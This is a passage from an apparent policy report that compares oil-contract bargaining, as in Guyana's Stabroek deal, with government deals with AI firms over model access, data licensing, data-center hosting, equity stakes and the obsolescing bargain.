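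As long as costs used up the full 75% of output, the state's half of the remainder was 12.5%. The state's share rose to 39.8% in August 2026, after the companies had recovered $55 billion about two years sooner than expected (Offshore Engineer, *Guyana Now Entitled to Nearly 40% of Production from Stabroek*, 2026). In November the government had to deny that a new gas project would push the share back to 12.5% (Santos, *Guyana Denies Oil Share Fell Back to 12.5%*, 2026).

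The law firm Clyde & Co reviewed the signing for the government in 2020 and found it lawful. But according to Stabroek News' *Exxon pressured gov't for speedy signing of 2016 pact* (2020), the review also found that the companies had pressed hard for a quick signature, citing commitments for drilling rigs. The reviewers thought it likely that Esso also wanted to sign before the government understood the Liza-2 results. Kaieteur News (2020) reported that, according to the review, officials based the memorandum asking Cabinet to approve the deal on an email from the company's side.

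The terms were also generous to the companies. West (2018) used a financial model built by the consultancy OpenOil to estimate that Guyana would receive 52% to 54% of the project's profits, compared with well over 60% in similar projects elsewhere. The IMF called the terms "relatively favourable to investors by international standards" (BusinessLIVE, *IMF urges Guyana to toughen deals with oil majors*, 2018).

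In 2020 the campaign group Global Witness said that the deal could cost Guyana up to $55 billion. That figure comes from another OpenOil model, which compared the deal with a contract on middling terms. It averages $1.3 billion a year over about 42 years, so a large part of the loss would fall decades from now. Global Witness later withdrew its report, saying it had overestimated the benefits of the oil by assuming that governments would not keep their climate commitments, but it stood by its evidence and OpenOil's model.

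Exxon replied that critics were comparing Guyana with established oil regions, where companies take less risk. This is a weak answer to West. According to OilNOW's *Guyana's oil deal and government share*, West's comparison covered Ghana, Senegal, Papua New Guinea, Mauritania and Guinea. None of these countries was an established oil region when it signed.

The government defended the terms on security grounds. Venezuela had claimed the waters by decree soon after the Liza-1 announcement, Guyana has a weak army, and ministers wanted large American and Chinese companies to stay as a deterrent. Clyde & Co found this "entirely reasonable", and it is a good reason to accept less money. But Guyana may not have had to accept so much less, since Exxon had just found oil and badly wanted to stay too.

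Clyde & Co also warned against hindsight. If Guyana had bargained harder, the companies might have refused and given up the unexplored parts of the block in 2018. That seems unlikely now, after many more discoveries, but the government could not have known that then. A later government has kept the contract. In the Department of Public Information's *Stabroek block oil contract not up for renegotiation*, it accepts that Guyana needed generous terms in 1999 to interest anyone in exploring, but says its predecessor failed to use the bargaining power gained from Liza-1.

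The critics are right about the timing, even if the $55 billion figure is much too high. In April 2016, officials knew that Esso was drilling a second well, Liza-2, to measure the discovery, and that the old licence had two more years to run. The well could show whether the deposit was unusually rich, which is the most valuable thing for a state to learn. Stabroek News' *Guyana gov't should probe Trotman role in Exxon deal* reports Global Witness's claim that experts had advised the minister to seek more information before signing. If Guyana had waited a few weeks, Esso might have lost its rigs and the project might have been delayed, but the government would have learned what it was selling. Esso's hurry should also have made ministers suspicious.

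### Remedies in oil and mining

A government can pay for its own geological surveys, or require companies to hand over theirs, and then publish the results. In the American auctions, publishing the neighbors' drilling results would have let outsiders bid without fear of the winner's curse. It should also have raised the neighbors' bids, because in Hendricks and Porter's model an informed firm offers more when public evidence makes its rivals optimistic. The government received geological reports from companies, but it used its own value estimates mainly to reject low offers, including the best bid on 15% of the tracts next to discoveries. The main limit of a survey is that only a well can confirm that there is oil.

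Competitive bidding lets a state get a good price without knowing the value, provided that at least two bidders know it and compete, but often too few firms bid. *Not Knowing the Competition*, a study of sealed-bid auctions, quotes a finding by Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) that 93% of the US offshore tracts sold between 1998 and 2002 attracted only one or two bids. An auction would have been difficult for Guyana in 2016 because Esso held the licence and nobody else had drilled there. Guyana can ask for more now that everyone knows the area has oil. Its new model contract raises the royalty to 10% and lowers the limit on cost recovery to 65%, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *Why does Guyana honour the Stabroek Block petroleum agreement?*.

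An independent financial model is probably the cheapest remedy. This spreadsheet combines the contract's terms with estimates of reserves, costs, prices and timing to calculate what each side will earn. The modeler then changes one estimate at a time to see which ones matter. OilNOW reports such an exercise for Stabroek, done to find how high the oil price must be for the companies to earn a return of 25% a year.

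| Size of field | Oil price needed for a 25% return |
|---|---|
| 450 million barrels | $75 |
| 750 million barrels | $50 |
| 1 billion barrels | In the $40s |

A table like this would have been very useful to Dennison in Texas. He thought a royalty would be worthwhile only if the oil price were much higher, but a larger field would have had the same effect, and Esso was already drilling to find out how large the field was. Negotiators can use a model to work out which missing fact is worth waiting for, even though it cannot show how much oil there is.

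Outside advisers mainly make up for a lack of skill. The CONNEX Support Unit, which grew out of a G7 initiative, provides developing countries with free lawyers, economists and geologists. The African Legal Support Facility, hosted by the African Development Bank, pays for experienced lawyers to help African governments with complex deals. Advisers who have worked on many contracts also narrow the information gap, because they know roughly what a well or a mine costs elsewhere. Published contracts let anyone make similar comparisons. But a government must bring advisers in early. Esso told the Guyanese that it would pay for an independent expert to help them assess Esso's development plans, but by then the contract was only weeks from being signed.

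### What an AI firm knows

A frontier AI firm has at least four kinds of information that a government usually lacks.

| What the firm knows | What can go wrong for the government |
|---|---|
| What its unreleased models can do | It signs a three-year contract for a model that the firm is about to replace |
| What its models cost to run | It cannot tell a real discount from a high price, or judge whether a later increase is fair |
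| How much power it will need, and where | It pays for a grid connection that the firm never uses |
| What it plans to do with data | It gives away records that will improve a product sold worldwide |

OpenAI's failed talks at Narvik showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge a firm's need for electricity. Learning about unreleased models is even harder, as the European Union's AI Office has found.

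An oil company buys from the state, so it benefits if the block looks poor. An AI firm that wants a government's health records has the same incentive to make them look ordinary. But a firm selling access to its models benefits if they look better than they are, and a data center developer may exaggerate its power needs to move up the queue for a grid connection. Officials who have learned from oil that companies understate value must therefore expect firms to overstate it in access deals.

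### Whether the firms can forecast

One objection is that AI firms don't know what is coming either. If so, the state and the firm are equally uncertain, and paying to close an information gap would be pointless.

The best evidence against the objection comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months.

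Some of the forecasting errors were very large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

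AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record. Four of its five settled predictions had failed, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The sample is tiny and consists of especially bold claims. The result is also compatible with Todd's findings, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, even though it could still help a government plan a power line.

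Todd's results do not prove that company leaders forecast well because of private information. Leaders have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and optimistic forecasts look accurate when progress is fast. Some outsiders also did well. The scenario *AI 2027*, written by forecasters outside the companies, predicted only somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated the actual pace at 65% of what they had predicted, and later at about 75%.

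Nobody can reliably say what AI will be worth in 2035, just as Exxon did not know in 2016 how much oil it would eventually find at Stabroek. Governments can address that uncertainty with terms that adjust to events. But a firm usually knows much more than a ministry about the next six to 18 months, when it will release its next model and decide whether to use a site. It also knows its own current costs.

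Governments can at least buy better forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that a team of superforecasters used to take weeks and charge thousands of dollars to answer. Officials should be a little wary of these forecasts, since the best human forecasters were among those who most underestimated AI. They also cannot use a forecast to recover facts that the firm has kept secret.

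### An equivalent of the geological survey

For an access deal, the closest equivalent is for the government to try several firms' models on its own work before signing. A benefits agency could take 500 old cases with known outcomes, remove the names and measure how often each model gets them right, how long staff spend correcting its answers and what each case costs. It should keep the cases secret so that no firm can train on them. Tests after signing serve a different purpose, which is to check whether the firm is keeping its promises.

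A geological map stays useful for decades, but a trial of AI models can be out of date within months. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% between the end of 2025 and September 2026. A government therefore needs a small permanent team that can repeat the trial before each purchase or renewal. The team still won't see unreleased models, so the government should ask the firm to state in writing whether it expects to release a better or cheaper one within, say, six months. If the firm says no and then releases one, the government should get the new model at the old price. Firms will resist revealing their plans, but many would probably accept the pricing term.

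For a data deal, the state can first list what records it holds, how complete they are and whether the law allows it to share them. It can then do the equivalent of drilling a test well by training an open-weight model on a sample of the records and comparing it with the same model without them. If the records make the model much better at predicting kidney failure, for instance, the state knows they are valuable. The state should run the test on its own computers so that no company can copy the sample.

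In a hosting deal, the state knows its grid better than the firm does, but it needs to find out what the firm would pay for power at its next-best site and whether the firm will really come. An energy consultant can estimate the price. The state can also require a large deposit, which the firm loses if it doesn't use its grid connection. This helps show whether the firm will come, because a firm that knows it needs the site risks little by paying the deposit.

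Competitive bidding carries over well to access deals, where several firms sell similar models. But a firm that has already run a free pilot knows more than its rivals, like the owner of a neighboring oil tract. It knows which tasks its model does well, how messy the files are and how much work the full contract will take. Its rivals will bid cautiously or stay away. The government should therefore own the results of every pilot and give them to all bidders, much as it might publish a geological survey. It would be worth sharing the results of OpenAI's work in Chile and Anthropic's on GOV.UK in this way.

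Financial models also transfer easily to hosting deals, because a data center's costs are mostly power, buildings and chips, whose prices an outsider can estimate. They are less useful for data deals until someone has measured what the data adds. Negotiation support bodies could advise on power contracts and tax terms now, but they would have to hire people who understand AI models, many of whom work for the firms or hope to. A regional pool of independent experts, shared by several governments, would be cheaper than each country searching for its own.

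Governments could easily repeat Guyana's mistake with AI. A minister might face a deadline from a firm that is about to release a new model or announce where it will build. Before signing, the minister should ask what the firm expects to learn or reveal in the next few months, and what the government would lose by waiting.

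## Payment terms when future value is unknown

No survey, auction or trial can show what oil will cost in 2040 or what an AI model will earn. Payment terms therefore set in advance how the government and the firm will divide whatever the project turns out to be worth. The choice of terms depends mainly on which side can better bear the risk and on what the government can measure.

### Six ways to pay the state

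A signature bonus is a lump sum that the company pays on signing. A flat royalty is a fixed share of output or revenue, owed whether or not the project makes a profit. The rate of a sliding-scale royalty rises with a measure such as the mineral's price. Under a profit share, the state takes a percentage of what remains after costs. A resource rent tax applies only after investors have earned a minimum return. With state equity, the government owns part of the company and collects dividends.

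| Instrument | Who bears the risk | What the state must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonus | The company | Nothing |
| Flat royalty | Mostly the company; the state shares the risk of low prices or output | Volume and price |
| Sliding-scale royalty | The state shares more of the price risk | Volume and price |
| Profit share | Both, though the state usually bears no losses | Revenue and costs |
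| Resource rent tax | The state, which may wait years for any payment | Revenue, costs, their timing and a fair return |
| State equity | The state, as an owner | Profits, and what the company does with them |

A resource rent tax works like a running account. Suppose a company spends $200 million and the law allows it a return of 10% a year. After one year it has $220 million to recover. If the project brings in $120 million of cash that year, $100 million remains, which grows to $110 million by the end of the second year. If it then brings in $150 million, the company has $40 million left over, and the state taxes only that. Such a tax rarely discourages a worthwhile project, but officials must check every cost for years and choose a rate of return without being able to observe the right one.

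Sliding-scale royalties are much easier to run. In CONNEX's *Drafting Better Contracts*, the economists Stefanie Heerwig and Iain Steel give the example of a copper mine that produces 400,000 tonnes a year. A flat 5% royalty would bring in $120 million at the 2019 price of about $6,000 a tonne, and about $185 million at the 2021 price of $9,300. A royalty that moved between 3% and 8% would bring in only about $70 million in 2019 but $300 million in 2021. Anyone can check the copper price on a public exchange, so the company has little room to cheat.

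However, price is only a rough guide to profit. If fuel costs and wages rise faster than the price of copper, the royalty rate can go up while the mine's profits fall. Chile and Peru therefore base their royalties on operating profit. Peru adds a minimum royalty on sales, so the state is paid something for its copper even when the company reports no profit.

### One project, three outcomes

Suppose a project costs $200 million and will earn revenue of $200 million, $400 million or $1,200 million, each equally likely. The table shows what the state receives under three payment terms, in millions of dollars.

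| Term | Revenue 200 | Revenue 400 | Revenue 1,200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% royalty | 20 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 40% profit share | 0 | 80 | 400 | 160 |

The fee and the royalty raise the same amount on average, but in the worst case the company loses 60 under the fee and 20 under the royalty. The profit share looks far better for the state partly because 40% is a high rate. A 15% share would pay 0, 30 and 150, which also averages 60. Comparing terms with the same average is the fairest way to see what the state gains or loses by taking on more risk.

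A poor government with teachers to pay may prefer a fixed fee of 60 to an uncertain payment, even after the company has discounted the fee for risk. But the fee is a bad deal for the state if the project succeeds. In the best case, the company makes a profit of 1,000, of which the state gets 6% under the fee, 12% under the royalty and still 40% under the profit share.

### Why terms that rise with success last longer

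A government that breaks a contract gains what the company would have kept, minus the cost of lawsuits, lost expertise and discouraged investors. Suppose that cost is 700. In the best case, the company would keep 940 under the fixed fee and 880 under the royalty, so the government would gain by taking over the project. Under the 40% profit share, the company would keep 600, so the government would lose by taking over. The company may therefore be safer with a deal that lets it keep less in the best case.

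History broadly supports this. In the same CONNEX collection, Louis Wells, who taught at Harvard Business School and advised governments on mining contracts, describes oil agreements that companies signed in the mid-1990s, when oil cost around $15 a barrel. Many gave the state a low share. When oil reached $140, governments across much of the world took more, and some companies went to arbitration. Wells thinks progressive royalties or income taxes would have made governments' reactions more predictable. Companies resist such terms because they hope to keep the windfall, but Wells doubts that they usually can.

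The best statistical evidence comes from Johannes Stroebel and Arthur van Benthem's study of 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (2013) finds that payments to the state rose roughly in proportion to the oil price in most of these contracts, and that this helps to explain why governments seized oil projects. It also finds that even the best possible contract will sometimes fail, because a company cannot know exactly how much a government would lose by seizing a project.

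Their study also complicates the case for progressive terms, under which the state earns less when prices fall. A contract can protect the state by paying it a steady amount, but then the company keeps the gains when prices are high, which is when the state is most tempted to seize the project. Companies offered more of this protection to countries that would lose a lot by seizing a project, and less to those that could run the oil fields themselves. A government that wants a steady income must therefore persuade the company that it will honor the contract when prices are high.

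### Inflated costs and the Iranian formulas

A profit share can pay the state too little if the company can exaggerate its costs, for instance by shifting profit to a sister company through overpriced equipment purchases. If a project has revenue of 400 and the company reports costs of 300 instead of 200, the state's 40% share falls from 80 to 40. A 10% royalty on revenue would also have paid 40, with far less auditing. But if revenue is 1,200, the company would have to report costs of more than 900 before the royalty paid the state more. Weak auditing is therefore a good reason to prefer a royalty for a project of moderate value, but a weaker one for a very lucrative project.

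A state can combine a royalty with a profit share. A 5% royalty plus 35% of the remaining profit would pay 10, 83 and 389 in the three cases. The state would get nearly as much as from a pure profit share in the best case, and would still get something in the worst.

Even an honest formula can leave out the most important issue, as the technical royalty formulas in Iran did. According to the historian Katayoun Shafiee, whose work Yew and colleagues cite, the formulas gave the company and the government something to bargain over while keeping control of the oil out of the negotiations. They also helped the company deflect the demands of oil workers, communists and nationalists.

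The 1933 concession replaced Iran's 16% share of profits with four shillings a ton plus a fifth of the dividends above a set level. The company's directors decided the dividends. After the Second World War, the British government pressed companies to hold dividends down, so a decision in London could limit Iran's income while the company's profits rose. Iran could argue for more shillings a ton, but it had no vote on the dividend, on how much oil to pump or on whom to train as engineers.

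Governments dealing with AI firms could easily make the same mistake. A ministry might win a good price for electricity without settling who may use the computers or when the firm may cut off service. The ministry should negotiate over control separately and give up some money for it if necessary. The US government did this when Nippon Steel bought US Steel. It took what IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) calls a "golden share", which carries special governance rights.

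### Charging for a data center

A royalty on electricity is probably the simplest charge on a data center, because a meter records how much the site uses and the contract fixes the rate per megawatt-hour. The Narvik site could use about 2 million megawatt-hours a year, so a rate of $10 would raise about $20 million a year, half of Norway's $40 million limit in the earlier example.

A profit share would work badly. A data center's owner often rents the computers to a related company, and can set the rent so that the data center makes almost no profit. If the tenant is an AI firm, relying on its accounts would be worse, because there is no obviously correct way to decide how much of a model's worldwide costs and revenue belongs to Norway.

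The state could instead take a share of the compute. Oil states have long taken some royalties in barrels, which helps when they don't trust the company's reported price. A site with 100,000 chips running all year supplies 876 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 5% of those hours would be worth about $88 million a year, far above Norway's limit in the example. A little over 2% would reach the limit. The state could ask for a larger share if it accepted hours that the owner would struggle to sell, such as nights and weekends.

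A big advantage of taking compute in kind instead of cash is that, if computing becomes scarce, the state's share automatically becomes more valuable and its universities can still get what they need. A fixed quantity of compute is also much easier to enforce than the "priority access" offered to Norwegian researchers.

But compute is harder to handle than oil, which a state can store for ten years without it becoming less useful. Unused chip-hours are lost, and a ten-year-old AI chip may be nearly worthless. The contract should therefore give the state a share of whatever chips the site is using at the time, connected well enough to run large models, and let the state sell the hours it can't use. A country with few AI researchers should probably take money instead of compute.

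### Paying for access

In an access deal the government usually pays the firm, so it faces the same question from the buyer's side. A fixed subscription is like a signature bonus because the government pays even if its staff never open the program. A price per use is closer to a royalty and leaves the firm with some of the risk that the model isn't useful.

A firm might also accept a share of the money its model saves, such as 10% of the fall in a benefits agency's processing costs. This gives the firm a reason to make the model work well. But it reverses the usual accounting problem, because the agency keeps the books and the firm has to worry that officials will understate the savings. An independent auditor would help, though for a small contract the audit might cost more than it is worth.

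For most governments, a price per use with a cap that falls over time would be good enough. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been dropping quickly, so a fixed price that looks fair in January can be far too high by December. The contract could set the cap at the firm's current public list price for a model of similar quality.

### Pricing data

A royalty is a rate multiplied by a volume and a price, and both volume and price are hard to establish for data. One tonne of copper is much like another, but a gigabyte of hospital scans may be very valuable or may duplicate what the firm already has. The first 10,000 records of a rare disease might improve a model a great deal and the next million very little. No public exchange quotes a price for tax files. Once a firm has mixed a government's records with trillions of words from elsewhere, it is extremely difficult to work out how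 much of the model's revenue they produced.

A better approach is to sell a limited right to use the data. A license can restrict the purpose, the time or both.

| | License limited by purpose | License limited by time |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Use the scans only to build a test for kidney disease | Use the scans for two years |
| Main advantage | The state can sell other uses to other firms | The state can raise the price once it knows what the data is worth |
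| Main weakness | Officials can't easily see what else the firm trains | The trained model keeps its value after the license ends |
| What fixes it | Training on the state's own computers | A fee for as long as the firm sells the model |

The purpose limit is usually more valuable because it identifies a product whose sales the state can measure. A health ministry could charge a modest yearly fee plus 3% of the kidney test's invoiced sales. A 3% royalty on what kidney scans contribute to a general chatbot would be meaningless, because nobody can measure that contribution. For general training, a fixed fee is the only practical choice, and the state should set it high enough to cover uses nobody has thought of yet.

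Time limits help mainly because the first price will probably be wrong. Publishers have already sold time-limited licenses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI could be worth over $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Governments could also accept credits, but only if they would have bought the service anyway.

### What OpenAI offered the US government

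Equity avoids some of these problems because a shareholder gains from everything the firm earns, whatever country it books the profit in. OpenAI proposed a version of this, a public wealth fund, in its April 2026 policy paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In early July the Financial Times reported that the company had gone further and offered the US government a 5% stake.

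The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a one-time sum of roughly $125 per American. The Decoder reported that the plan called for every leading American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a common fund, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as "very preliminary" and said that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

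Little seems to have come of it. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that no details of the White House's discussions were public as of July. In October, Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, still treated an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion and considered it a bad one.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger transfer, in a bill that would require certain AI companies to hand over half of their equity to a fund, along with votes and board seats. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough for a yearly dividend of $1,000 per person. That would cost about $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. AI companies mostly pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares every year to make these payments. The companies or their shareholders might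 also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

OpenAI models its proposal on Alaska's Permanent Fund, but the resemblance is weak. Alaska owned the oil and had a clear right to payment. Its fund also reduces risk by investing oil money in many industries, whereas an AI fund would put public money into a handful of similar companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight technology companies with large AI businesses already make up over 40% of the S&P 500's value, so Americans with ordinary pension funds are heavily exposed to them.

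Equity can still pay very well. The US government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for a 9.9% stake in August 2025, and the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026. Other chip stocks also rose sharply, so the government was partly lucky. Unlike royalties, shares can also be diluted. If a firm issues a quarter more shares to raise money, a 5% stake shrinks to 4% unless the contract protects it.

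A government outside the firm's home state has a much weaker claim to a gift of shares. It might do better to ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at today's price. Warrants are likely the closest a small state can get to a share of an AI firm's worldwide success. Suppose a host state gets warrants on $100 million of an AI firm's shares in return for cheap power. If the share price triples, the warrants are worth $200 million. If it falls, they are worth nothing, but the state has lost only the discount on its power. The firm can't reduce the payment by moving costs between countries, and a listed firm's share price is public.

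### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI firm would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly rather than a particular host state.

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The firm gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a firm with a profit of $2 trillion would owe

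1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $800 billion ≈ $171 billion.

Saudi Aramco's record profit of $161 billion in 2022 was about 0.16% of world output, so the company would have owed only around $600 million.

The timing of a profit-sharing agreement matters a great deal, because a firm gives up little by promising a share of profits it will probably never make but would fight hard to keep them once they arrived. Governments have the same reason to agree on progressive oil terms before anyone drills. The agreement's main weakness is the definition of profit, since a firm could become hugely powerful while reinvesting everything, reporting a loss and owing nothing. Owners could also avoid paying by moving the best technology into a company that hadn't signed.

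No frontier AI firm appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a related rule from 2019, which capped investors' returns and left the rest to its non-profit parent. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with a stake of about 26% for the non-profit. The proposals of 2026 also rely on shares, which gain value even if a firm reports no profit. But OpenAI's 5% would stay at 5% however rich the company became, while the clause would take a rising portion. A public fund could get closer to the clause with warrants that pay out only at extremely high valuations.

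### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a firm may regulate it less strictly. When news of OpenAI's offer broke, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose over $4 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly to protect themselves against regulation.

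Owning shares in particular firms gives a government a reason to favor them over their rivals. Governments already profit when companies do through corporate tax, and the US federal rate of 21% of taxable profits is much larger than a 5% stake, but that tax treats all companies alike. Share prices also react to regulators' decisions within minutes, so officials would immediately see how much a strict decision had cost the government. This conflict of interest is a strong objection to taking shares, especially when the firm offering them is waiting for the government's permission.

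In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Ownership can also increase control. Sanders's bill, for example, would give the public votes it could use to demand more safety testing. Whether a government used those votes that way would depend on who was in office and how badly it needed the money.

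Royalties can create the same conflict. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties on American offshore oil and also enforced safety rules on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department split the agency so that one office collected the money and another inspected the rigs. A government that takes shares in an AI firm should separate these roles from the start. It could put the shares in a fund with independent managers, keep the fund's staff away from decisions about model releases, and pay for the safety regulator out of general taxes.

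## How bargaining power shifts after the investment

A company that has just spent $5 billion on an oil field is much easier to pressure than one still deciding whether to invest, so even good payment terms may not last. Once the company has built the wells, the host state can demand higher taxes, a new contract or the whole project. Raymond Vernon described this pattern, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

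The idea depends on four premises.

1. The investor's money is sunk.
2. The asset cannot move to another country.
3. The state can run the asset without the investor, or hire someone who can.
4. Nobody outside the country enforces the contract.

The state's advantage shrinks when any of these fails. Eden, Lenway and Schuler give several examples in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program partly by moving their drilling rigs abroad and partly by getting help from the US government. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

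Governments can use their new power without seizing anything. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) notes that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, taking it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. The paper also cites a count of at least 1,535 foreign firms in 76 developing countries that had to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. But these firms held less than 5% of the foreign investment in those countries, so most investors kept their property even in the worst years, which Vernon's premises do not explain.

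### When a state keeps the deal

Thomas and Worrall argue that a state that seizes one project loses the payments and investment that would have followed. A contract can therefore hold without a court to enforce it, as long as keeping it is always worth more to the state than breaking it. Economists call this a self-enforcing contract.

In its simplest form, the state receives a payment T every year. It could instead seize the project for a one-time gain G, after which the company leaves and pays nothing more. The state gives a dollar next year a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, compared with a dollar today. The yearly payments are then worth

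T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and the state keeps the deal if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

If seizure would bring in $500 million, the company must pay a patient government with δ = 0.9 at least $50 million a year to leave the project alone. A less patient government with δ = 0.8 needs $100 million a year. A minister who faces an election or a debt crisis might have a δ of 0.5 and would need $250 million a year. Companies therefore have good reason to care how long a government expects to last.

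If the company can't afford the payment, it can reduce G by investing less. Thomas and Worrall show that the company can do better by investing in stages and paying the state later. The table compares two promises, in millions of dollars, to a government with δ = 0.9.

| At the start of | Value of 50 a year from year 1 | Value of 68.6 a year from year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Year 2 | 500 | 556 |
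| Year 3 | 500 | 617 |
| Year 4 and after | 500 | 686 |

Both promises are worth the same on the first day, but the second promise becomes more valuable as the payments get closer, so the company can safely have $686 million at stake by the fourth year. The company starts small and adds to the project as the state has more to lose. The company's share of future profits shrinks over time, as Vernon predicted, but here both sides expect this from the start.

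The argument assumes that the state doesn't much mind waiting. A government that needs cash now may refuse a contract that pays nothing for three years, even though the delay would bring a bigger project. Seizure is also a greater risk in good years, because high output gives the state more to take. Thomas and Worrall find that the company must then promise the state more in later years.

The temptation to seize the fields also depends on the oil price. Stroebel and van Benthem's *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* finds that companies gave less price protection to states able to run the fields themselves. This fits the same logic, because Vernon's third premise held more strongly in those states. The paper also finds that the timing of seizures is consistent with its model.

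### After the gunboats left

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from a change in American, British and French foreign policy. Until the late 1960s, an oil company from one of these countries could hope that its government would use force if a host state broke a contract, as happened in Iran in 1953. Military interventions by the three countries then fell from about 2.4 a year to one, with the shift coming in 1967. Seizures of foreign companies in all industries rose from around 15 a year to 40.

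Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, use this change to test whether companies delay when nobody protects them. They examine 7,450 oil and gas fields in 75 countries, owned by 144 firms, that began production between 1960 and 1999. For each field, they count the years it took to produce 66% of its first 35 years' output. A higher number means the company left more of that output until later.

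The triple-difference design compares fields that started before the break with fields that started after it. It also compares countries where law and parliament constrained the ruler, so that companies could rely on local courts throughout, with countries that lacked those constraints. Finally, it compares American, British and French firms with firms from other rich countries, which had never had military protection to lose. If higher oil prices or new technology had caused the delay, firms from all these countries should have been affected.

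| Firms | Extra delay in weakly governed countries after the break |
|---|---|
| American, British and French | 4.0 years |
| Others | 0.5 years, too imprecise to tell from zero |
| All firms together | 3.3 years |
| Triple difference | 2.0 years |

Paltseva and colleagues describe the overall delay as about three years. The triple-difference estimate of two years is the safest figure because it also removes anything specific to one firm in one country, or to one country in one period. The direction of the result is very solid, since it held in all 45 versions they tried and none of 500 random reshufflings of the data came close to the same effect. Firms from other countries had already been delaying before 1967, so the American, British and French firms seem to have caught up with them.

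The government's share of resource rent also rose by about 20 percentage points in weakly governed countries, relative to countries with strong institutions. It rose even under contracts signed before 1967. This estimate is less certain than the one for the delay, because oil prices jumped in 1973 and OPEC was growing stronger in the same years. But the increase was much smaller where the companies came from other countries, which suggests that the loss of military protection also mattered.

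Paltseva and colleagues estimate that delay cost each country an average of more than $1 billion in revenue a year, assuming a price of $75 a barrel and a discount rate of 10%. They conclude that the larger share more than made up for this. A rough calculation supports them. A state that gets half of a field's rent of 100 receives 50, but if delay reduces the rent to 88 and the state's share rises to 70%, it receives about 62. This comparison covers only fields that companies developed, however. Undeveloped fields earn the state nothing, and after 1967 companies also took up fewer new licenses in weakly governed countries than elsewhere.

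The process partly reversed after Iran's revolution in 1979, when American troops arrived in Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar with their governments' consent. Fields that started just after the troops arrived produced their oil sooner, and the governments' share of rent fell. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the theory, which predicts that outside protection brings investment forward and leaves the host state with a smaller share of the rent.

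### Sunk cost in a data center

The World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* applies Vernon's idea to data centers and chip factories. After a company has built one, the host government can raise a tax rate it had promised to keep low, reopen the terms for land or power, require data to stay in the country or, in extreme cases, take the site. Companies that expect this may commit for shorter periods, transfer fewer skills and create less local value. Their usual legal defense is a stabilization clause.

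The Narvik example shows how large the shift could be. Before construction, Norway's limit on special charges was about $40 million a year. Suppose the building, cooling and grid equipment then cost $2 billion, and financing a replacement in another country would cost $200 million a year. The company would now stay until the charges reached about $240 million a year, six times the earlier limit, because leaving would also mean paying for that replacement.

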